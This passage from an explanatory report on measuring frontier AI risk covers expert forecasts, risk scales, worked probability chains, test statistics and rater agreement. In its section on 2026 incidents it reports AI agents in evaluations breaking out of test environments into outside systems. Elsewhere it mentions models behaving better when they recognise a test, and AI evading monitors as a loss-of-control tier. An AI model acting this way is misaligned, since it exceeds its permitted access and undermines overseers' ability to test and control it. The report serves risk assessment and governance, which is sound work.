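With this method, an expert can consider minor harm the most likely result and still record a 10% chance of catastrophe, whereas an ordinary risk matrix forces the assessor to choose one outcome. MIT's chart then reduces each answer to two coordinates, expected severity and the likelihood of significant harm, which loses some of this information. If expected severity is an average of level numbers, it has the usual weakness of averages on an ordinal scale. An expert who is certain of level 3 gets the same value as one who is evenly split between levels 1 and 5.

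Adding up the probabilities for the 24 risks wouldn't give the overall chance of a catastrophe, because that depends on how much the risks overlap. Suppose each had a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 92% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if they were 24 descriptions of the same few events. The experts rated each risk separately, so their answers don't show which figure is closer.

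The Forecasting Research Institute defines its outcomes more precisely. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%.

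The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population, now over 800 million people, would die within five years. Experts answered for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and for one where, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks:

| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
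| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If AI progress is rapid, the median estimate is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. In that scenario, experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI.

In answering the two questions, the same experts consider one kind of event more likely than not and the other unlikely, so "major harm from AI" needs a stated severity. A scale that put both under "catastrophic" would be meaningless.

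A median shows little about how much forecasters disagree. A median of 10% could come from a panel whose members all say 10%, or from one in which nearly half say 0.1% and nearly half say 50%. The institute's forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe could kill so many people. The institute also reports more of the distribution for one question, the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031. If progress is rapid, the median expert forecast is $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. The 2025 figure was nearly $21 billion. These forecasts are easier to check than the others because the FBI publishes the losses.

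### The ratings side by side

The company ratings in the table are those of August and September 2026.

| Rating | Likelihood | Severity | Merged level | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra | Not rated | Implied by the threshold | None; "Critical" grades capability | No separate grade; earlier doubts raised the level |
| Anthropic: misalignment | In words, for parts of the argument | Catastrophic harm only | "Low" | Doubt raised the level from "very low" |
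| Anthropic: automated AI research | Not given separately | Catastrophic harm only | "Low" | Lower than in earlier reports |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Not given separately | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | "Low" | Substantial uncertainty |
| MIT: 24 AI risks | A probability for each severity level | Five levels | None; a chart shows both measures | No separate grade |
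| Forecasting Research Institute: major AI harms | Percentages by date | Deaths or financial loss | None | No separate grade; differences between groups |

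## Building and testing a scale for frontier AI with few incidents

None of the AI ratings compared above reports likelihood, severity, a merged level and confidence separately. Researchers have proposed scales that come closer to doing so. The most detailed one adapts a method from nuclear engineering, where assessors also have to rate accidents that have rarely or never happened.

### Published proposals

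Two proposals imitate the Torino scale for asteroids. One, *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018), uses six colours to rate the risk of catastrophes over the next 100 years. The colour depends on the probability of the catastrophe if researchers know it. If they don't, as with AI, the colour depends on how much preventive action the risk requires. AI is rated "red" and asteroids "green". A government could not use the colour to decide how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, because somebody has to judge how much prevention is needed before choosing the colour.

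Science 2.0's *A Torino Scale for Artificial Intelligence and What to Do With It* rates AI threats from 0 to 10. A threat to human existence gets a 10 if its probability is above 1 in 10,000 and a 9 if it is lower. An existential threat with a one-in-a-trillion chance therefore ranks above a major social disruption with a 40% chance, which gets an 8. The article calls the likelihoods "totally arbitrary" and warns against using the levels to allocate resources.

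*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a full method and a spreadsheet for applying it. In a nuclear plant, probabilistic risk assessment means listing the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and estimating the probability of each. Engineers can base these estimates on the known failure rates of pumps and valves. An AI model has no such parts, so its assessors must rely much more on judgement.

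The assessors work through the AI's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from an AI that does something dangerous well and harm from one that does something useful badly. They then write the most serious possibilities up as step-by-step scenarios and choose a severity and a likelihood for each. This table gives the level, from 0 to 9:

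| Likelihood | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–10% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1–1% | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.01–0.1% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.001–0.01% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
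| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Below 1 in a trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The levels roughly follow expected deaths, with a few reversals. For example, a 0.1% chance of 500 million deaths (500,000 expected deaths) is level 8, while a 10% chance of 3.5 million deaths (350,000 expected deaths) is level 9. The table also has no row for probabilities between one in 100 million and one in a trillion.

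Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors log the quality of their evidence, their main assumptions and how much the estimate depends on those assumptions, but they do not grade confidence separately. When members of a team still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate. This raises the estimate to account for uncertainty, but a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell whether the team agreed on a high level or one member insisted on it. The 2025 version of the spreadsheet was still in initial user testing, so it has no record of accuracy yet.

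### Fixing the system, population and period

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that can operate computers, and assessors want to rate the risk that criminals will use it to cause a deadly blackout. They use the table above and add a confidence grade.

The assessors first have to say which system they are rating. On the form designed by Wisakanto and colleagues, they record the exact version, the safeguards, the tools the AI can use and how much access they have to it. They also record whether the rating covers one version or a whole product line, including future models. In the example, the rating covers version 1.0 with its safeguards on, running on the company's own servers.

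They also have to consider uses the company never intended. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier AI remain immature and that most organizations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. A company that rated its agent only as an office assistant would omit the blackout from its assessment.

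The example covers the whole world for 12 months after release. A longer period could raise the level without any change in the danger.

### Defining the severity bands

A severity band needs thresholds that different assessors would apply in the same way. This is difficult for AI because the possible harms include deaths, financial losses, unemployment and damage to democracy, and a designer has to decide how much of one is as severe as a given amount of another.

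Wisakanto and colleagues equate one death with $10 million of damage in most of their severity bands. For example, 700 deaths correspond to $7 billion and 3.5 million deaths to $35 trillion. But the band that starts at 40,000 deaths starts at $40 billion, or $1 million per death. A $100 billion loss without deaths therefore falls in that band, whereas at the usual rate it would be one band lower.

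The bands also differ between studies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls an outcome "catastrophic", its highest severity, if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On the scale above, a million deaths is the fourth of six severities. Anyone comparing two AI ratings has to compare these definitions first.

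For the blackout, the assessors choose the band from 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths. They would rate smaller and larger disasters separately, because likelihood falls as severity rises.

### Breaking the harm into a chain

Few people have a useful intuition about the chance that criminals will use a particular AI agent to kill 40,000 people. The assessors therefore divide the scenario into events that have to happen in order, and estimate the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

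- Misuse: a criminal group gets past the safeguards and obtains the help it needs (0.3).
- Attack: having obtained that help, the group attacks a power grid (0.1).
- Mass deaths: the attack causes a blackout that kills between 40,000 and 3.5 million people (0.02).

Multiplying these gives 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000. The probabilities have to be conditional because the events are related. A group skilled enough to get past the safeguards is probably also better than average at attacking a grid. If the assessors used the success rate of an average criminal group for the last event, the product would be too low.

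Small errors in the parts can add up to a large error in the whole. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction:

| | Lowest | Central | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Attack | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mass deaths | 0.0067 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Whole chain | 0.00002 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |
| Level | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The highest result is 729 times the lowest, a range almost as wide as three tenfold likelihood bands. If the errors are unrelated, the three estimates are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range is also 90% likely to contain the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the chain is about 0.00009 to 0.004, or levels 4 to 6. But the errors may well be related, because assessors who overestimate the skill of criminals will probably do so for all three events. In that case,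 the wider range is more realistic.

Splitting a scenario into more events can also make the product of their probabilities misleadingly small. Ten events with a probability of 0.5 each give about 0.001, even if several are almost certain once the others have happened. Assessors should divide a scenario only where they have different evidence for each part.

### Eliciting the probabilities

When there are no records to count, the estimates come from expert elicitation. The organizer chooses different experts for each part of the chain. Security testers could estimate the chance of misuse, intelligence analysts the chance of an attack, and grid engineers the chance of mass deaths. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (*Risk Tiers*, 2025) point out that governments may be better placed than AI companies to judge what malicious groups can do.

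The organizer should also test the experts on questions with known answers, so the experts learn whether their ranges are too narrow. Reviewers of Wisakanto and colleagues' method asked for such exercises. The experts then give private estimates and revise them after seeing each other's anonymous answers, as in the IPCC's land report. The organizer combines the revised estimates.

The rule for combining experts' estimates can change the level. Suppose five experts put the chance of mass deaths at 0.002, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.3. The median is 0.02, which gives level 5. The mean is 0.076, which gives a chain probability of about 0.0023 and level 6. Using the median limits the effect of one extreme answer, but it also discards information about how likely that expert thinks mass deaths are. An organizer who chooses the rule after seeing the answers can therefore choose between the two levels.

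Saeri and colleagues used a three-round procedure of this kind with 272 experts in late 2025. For the risk they call "dangerous capabilities", the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion. A larger panel would narrow it even if the extra experts knew nothing new about AI. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

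### Merging and stating confidence

A table like the one above is a reasonable way to combine likelihood and severity because it roughly follows expected loss. Multiplying rank numbers is worse, and adding a third factor does not help. Stelling and colleagues quote one AI provider's rule, which multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score from 1 to 64. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, a very unlikely, extremely severe and almost undetectable hazard scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A very likely, extremely severe hazard that is easy to detect also scores 16, although it calls for a different response.

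Designers also need a rule for combining the ratings of several scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues use the highest level among them, so that averaging doesn't hide a serious danger. But this rule can understate the risk when one harm is split into several scenarios. Five scenarios that are each as likely and severe as the blackout are each rated level 5, although their combined probability of about 0.003 is level 6. Assessors should therefore add the probabilities of different routes to the same harm before looking up the level.

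The confidence grade needs a definition that readers won't mistake for a probability. Canadian avalanche professionals define confidence as "an expression of the degree of certainty about a prediction", according to The Avalanche Review, and a reader could easily take that to mean the chance that the prediction comes true. For AI, the grade could describe the strength of knowledge behind the rating, followed by the reasons and the evidence that would change it. The full rating of the invented agent might read:

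| Part | Rating |
|---|---|
| System | Version 1.0, with safeguards on, on the company's servers |
| Event | Criminal attack on a power grid that kills 40,000 to 3.5 million people |
| Area and period | Worldwide, 12 months from release |
| Likelihood | About 6 in 10,000 |
| Level | 5 out of 9, with a plausible range of 4 to 7 |
| Confidence | Low |
| Reasons | Testers have tried to bypass the safeguards, but the chances of an attack and of mass deaths rest on expert judgement |
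| What would change it | A reliable public method of bypassing the safeguards would raise the level to 6; safeguards that cut the chance of misuse to 3% would lower it to 4 |

The last row comes from the chain. The probability would be 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 if misuse were certain, and 0.00006 if the chance of misuse were 3%.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that a safety claim needs stronger support as a system becomes more dangerous, but that AI developers have no standard for how much support is enough. A rating of "5, low confidence" might be acceptable for a limited trial but not for worldwide release, where the possible harm is greater.

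### Quantitative risk models

Frontier AI has few incidents from which to estimate a starting rate, but risk modellers can start from the rate of harm that people already cause without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do this for cyberattacks and similar threats. Modellers estimate how often attackers act, how likely each tactic in an attack is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then estimate ranges for how these figures would change if attackers had an AI with a given score on a test. A computer draws thousands of random values from those ranges to produce a distribution for the total risk.

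Modest changes in attack frequency and success rate can multiply into a large change in expected loss. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises attempts to six per group and the success rate to 8%, the expected loss becomes $48 million, or 2.4 times as much. AI is responsible for the extra $28 million, so reporting the whole $48 million as "AI risk" would wrongly include the $20 million expected without AI.

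*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to cybercrime. It uses scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to indicate what an AI can do, and separately estimates how AI changes the success, number and targets of attacks. It also compares estimates from human experts with those from language models, which could update a risk model much faster when a new AI appears.

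In these models, experts have to guess how test scores translate into harm, because no past data show, for example, how much a ten-point rise on a hacking benchmark increases the success of real criminals. The method is also better suited to harms that resemble existing ones. There is a baseline rate for ransomware attacks but none for an AI escaping human control.

### What clean tests can prove

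Controlled tests can provide evidence about individual parts of the chain. For example, if security testers get past a filter in 30% of attempts, Wisakanto and colleagues would consider how closely the test resembled real conditions, then treat the figure as partial evidence of how likely misuse is.

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is approximately 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%. The bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of no failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

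A 1% success rate per attempt may be far too high, because a group that made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need three million trials without a success to bring the upper bound on this rate down to one in a million. They also cannot test the whole chain this way, because they cannot stage thousands of deadly blackouts.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent, but trials in AI tests often are not. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 requests, each reworded in ten ways, and the model always treats the ten versions alike. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 10%. Trials on the same model also share its hidden flaws, so repeating them cannot reveal a flaw that only an unusual input would trigger.

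The trials also have to represent real use. Testers use a fixed set of requests, but attackers keep trying new ones until one works. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and users may later give it tools that the testers didn't have. Graders can also miss failures. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of 2%.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

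In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during tests. Because of cases like these, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats it as documented that frontier models have crossed the boundaries of test environments and affected real systems.

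The incidents are direct evidence about the early part of some catastrophic scenarios. An assessor can no longer defend the estimate that a capable agent in a poorly isolated hacking test is very unlikely to get out of the test environment and act on other people's computers. The incidents also show that safeguards can fail in ways the developers did not foresee, which is a reason to lower confidence in other ratings that depend on the same safeguards.

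Incident reports alone do not provide a rate, because a rate also requires the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. Ten incidents in 1,000 runs would be far more worrying than ten in 10 million. Agents that break out together in one badly configured evaluation count as one containment failure, however many there are.

The incidents are weaker evidence about the later parts of a catastrophe. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the danger of losing control of an AI into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and breaks these into 13 measurable aspects. A break-in during a hacking test is good evidence of capability, but much weaker evidence that the AI has a lasting motive to cause harm or could hide from people trying to stop it.

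Researchers can use small incidents to estimate how often large ones will occur if they know how quickly frequency falls as severity rises. Suppose ten AI incidents a year each cost at least $1 million. If each tenfold increase in losses makes incidents five times rarer, a loss of at least $10 billion would be expected 0.016 times a year, or about once every 63 years. If each tenfold increase makes them 20 times rarer, it would be expected once every 16,000 years. Researchers could not tell which ratio is right from a few years of small incidents, and the largest disasters might have different causes.

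Incident records also depend on what people report and how they classify it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a large collection of incidents. Agreement was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. One person made the final decision on all 1,200 incidents used as the reference, so the weak agreement could reflect errors in the ranking, the records or that person's labels. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a language model deciding whether incidents matched a risk involving autonomous vehicles scored 0.51 for agreement with human raters, who scored 0.80 with one another. Automated incident counts would need checking before anyone used them to set a level.

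### Numbers or descriptions

Caputo and colleagues prefer numerical risk tiers where modelling is possible. With numbers, a company can link an AI's capabilities to the expected harm and see whether a safeguard makes the harm less likely or less severe. It can also set a "risk budget" and choose the cheapest safeguards that bring the total risk below a limit. Cybersecurity suits this approach because organizations already report many attacks, and AI will probably cause minor damage to weak systems before it can cause major damage to strong ones.

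Critics reply that probability estimates for unprecedented disasters have no sound basis. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts them with car insurance, where insurers can look at past accidents among similar drivers. No comparable record exists for human extinction caused by AI, so on this view an estimate of 0.0006 is a guess, despite its apparent precision.

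Wisakanto and colleagues use tenfold bands partly to avoid this false precision. They also argue that global catastrophes don't need a precise probability, because even a very small chance implies a large expected loss. That is a good reason not to ignore such a risk, but it doesn't show how much to spend on reducing it. A one-in-a-million chance of 500 million deaths means 500 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-thousand chance means 500,000.

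Caputo and colleagues recommend tiers based on scenarios when the error range is too wide for numbers. The highest tier describes a scenario that has fully happened, and lower tiers describe partial versions of it. For loss of control, a lower tier might be an AI that has evaded its monitors in a test, and the next tier up might be an AI that has done so in real use. Anyone can check these descriptions against events, but developers would have to act well before the highest tier, because by then the catastrophe has occurred. If scenarios can't be defined either, the fallback is a capability level like OpenAI's.

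Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. The blackout rating's range of 4 to 7 is narrow enough if the company's policy is to stop a release at level 8, but not if the policy is to stop at level 6, because the true level could be on either side of that threshold. Replacing the numbers with a word such as "moderate" would leave the assessor just as unsure and make the uncertainty harder for readers to notice.

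Caputo and colleagues would handle borderline cases with a safety buffer that grows as measurement gets worse and the tiers get more serious. With a buffer of one level, a company would apply the safeguards for level 6 to a system rated 5. It could still publish the rating of 5 so that readers can separate the estimate from the precaution.

### Tests that are possible now

Waiting for catastrophes is not a practical way to test whether catastrophe ratings are accurate. Suppose each AI system in a group has a yearly chance of catastrophe of either 0.0006 or 0.006. If the higher figure were correct, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 500 system-years would be about 5%, so a clean record of that length would begin to cast doubt on it. With a dozen comparable systems in use at a time, accumulating 500 system-years would take more than 40 years.

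Researchers can already test whether independent raters agree. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) is a security analysis of a system that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people rated threats on 21 narrow factors, and a formula converted their answers into severity bands. Pairs of raters got the same band 92% of the time. This figure includes agreement by chance, which can be high if most threats fall in one band.

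Raters agree less when they have to interpret the evidence. Two assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched on 60% of the controls and were within one point on 96.7%. They disagreed mainly when documents described a control but there was no evidence that anyone enforced it. Assessors of AI companies' safety policies are likely to face the same problem.

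In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI's responses about mental health. Their ratings of the severity of possible harm had a reliability of only 0.186, where 1 would mean that all differences in the ratings came from the responses rather than the raters. The experts disagreed most about the most dangerous responses. They disagreed consistently because they had different views of good clinical practice, so clearer instructions would not resolve it. A test of an AI risk scale should therefore measure agreement on likelihood, severity and confidence separately.

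Assessors can also make short-term forecasts about events related to the chain, such as whether outside testers will bypass a new safeguard within 30 days. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A good record would be a reason to trust an assessor's estimate of misuse, but it would be little evidence that they can tell a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-100,000 chance, because questions with quick answers rarely involve such small probabilities.

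The confidence grade needs to be tested separately, by checking whether assessors revise low-confidence ratings more often than high-confidence ones at the same level. Even high-confidence ratings could change because different people assessed them. *AgentStripes* (2026), a system for rating AI agents' capabilities, had different panels of judges rate the same agents. When the evidence was identical, 13.2% of the ratings changed, and when the evidence file also differed, 25.1% did. If assessors revised 10% of high-confidence ratings and 40% of low-confidence ones, about 32 ratings of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several companies publishing a few ratings for every model could reach that number within a few years.

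### Why the tests are hard to run

Developers release new models within months, so a rating may be out of date before anyone can check it. Caputo and colleagues want developers to rate a system before, during and after its main training, after the later training that shapes its behaviour, and again after release if its abilities or the threats change. Frequent ratings provide more data but make revisions harder to interpret. A risk level can rise because the model improved, because attackers learned a new trick or because assessors found an old mistake. Only the last means the original rating was wrong. To tell these causes apart, assessors could keep an unchanged copy of each model and rate it again when they have new evidence.

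A high rating may also prompt new safeguards that prevent the harm, which makes a correct estimate look like a false alarm, as can happen with outbreaks. Assessors can reduce this problem by publishing one rating that assumes the new safeguards are absent and another that includes them. Testers could check the first rating by attacking a copy of the model without the new safeguards in an isolated environment, though the incidents of 2026 show that the isolation needs testing too.

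AI developers mostly rate their own risks. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that their products are safe enough, and outside bodies inspect them. An AI company that sets the limit, gathers the evidence and chooses the risk level has an interest in a low rating each time. Even honest staff may lean towards a low rating on every uncertain judgement, and averaging their answers would not remove that bias.

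Outside assessors would help, but only if they could also gather evidence. Ratings in *AgentStripes* changed about twice as often when both the panel and the evidence file changed as when only the panel did. An independent panel that sees only the tests a company has selected may reach the company's conclusion because of that selection. Caputo and colleagues add that companies can come to influence the auditors and regulators who oversee them, and that the public and governments, not developers, should decide how much risk to accept.
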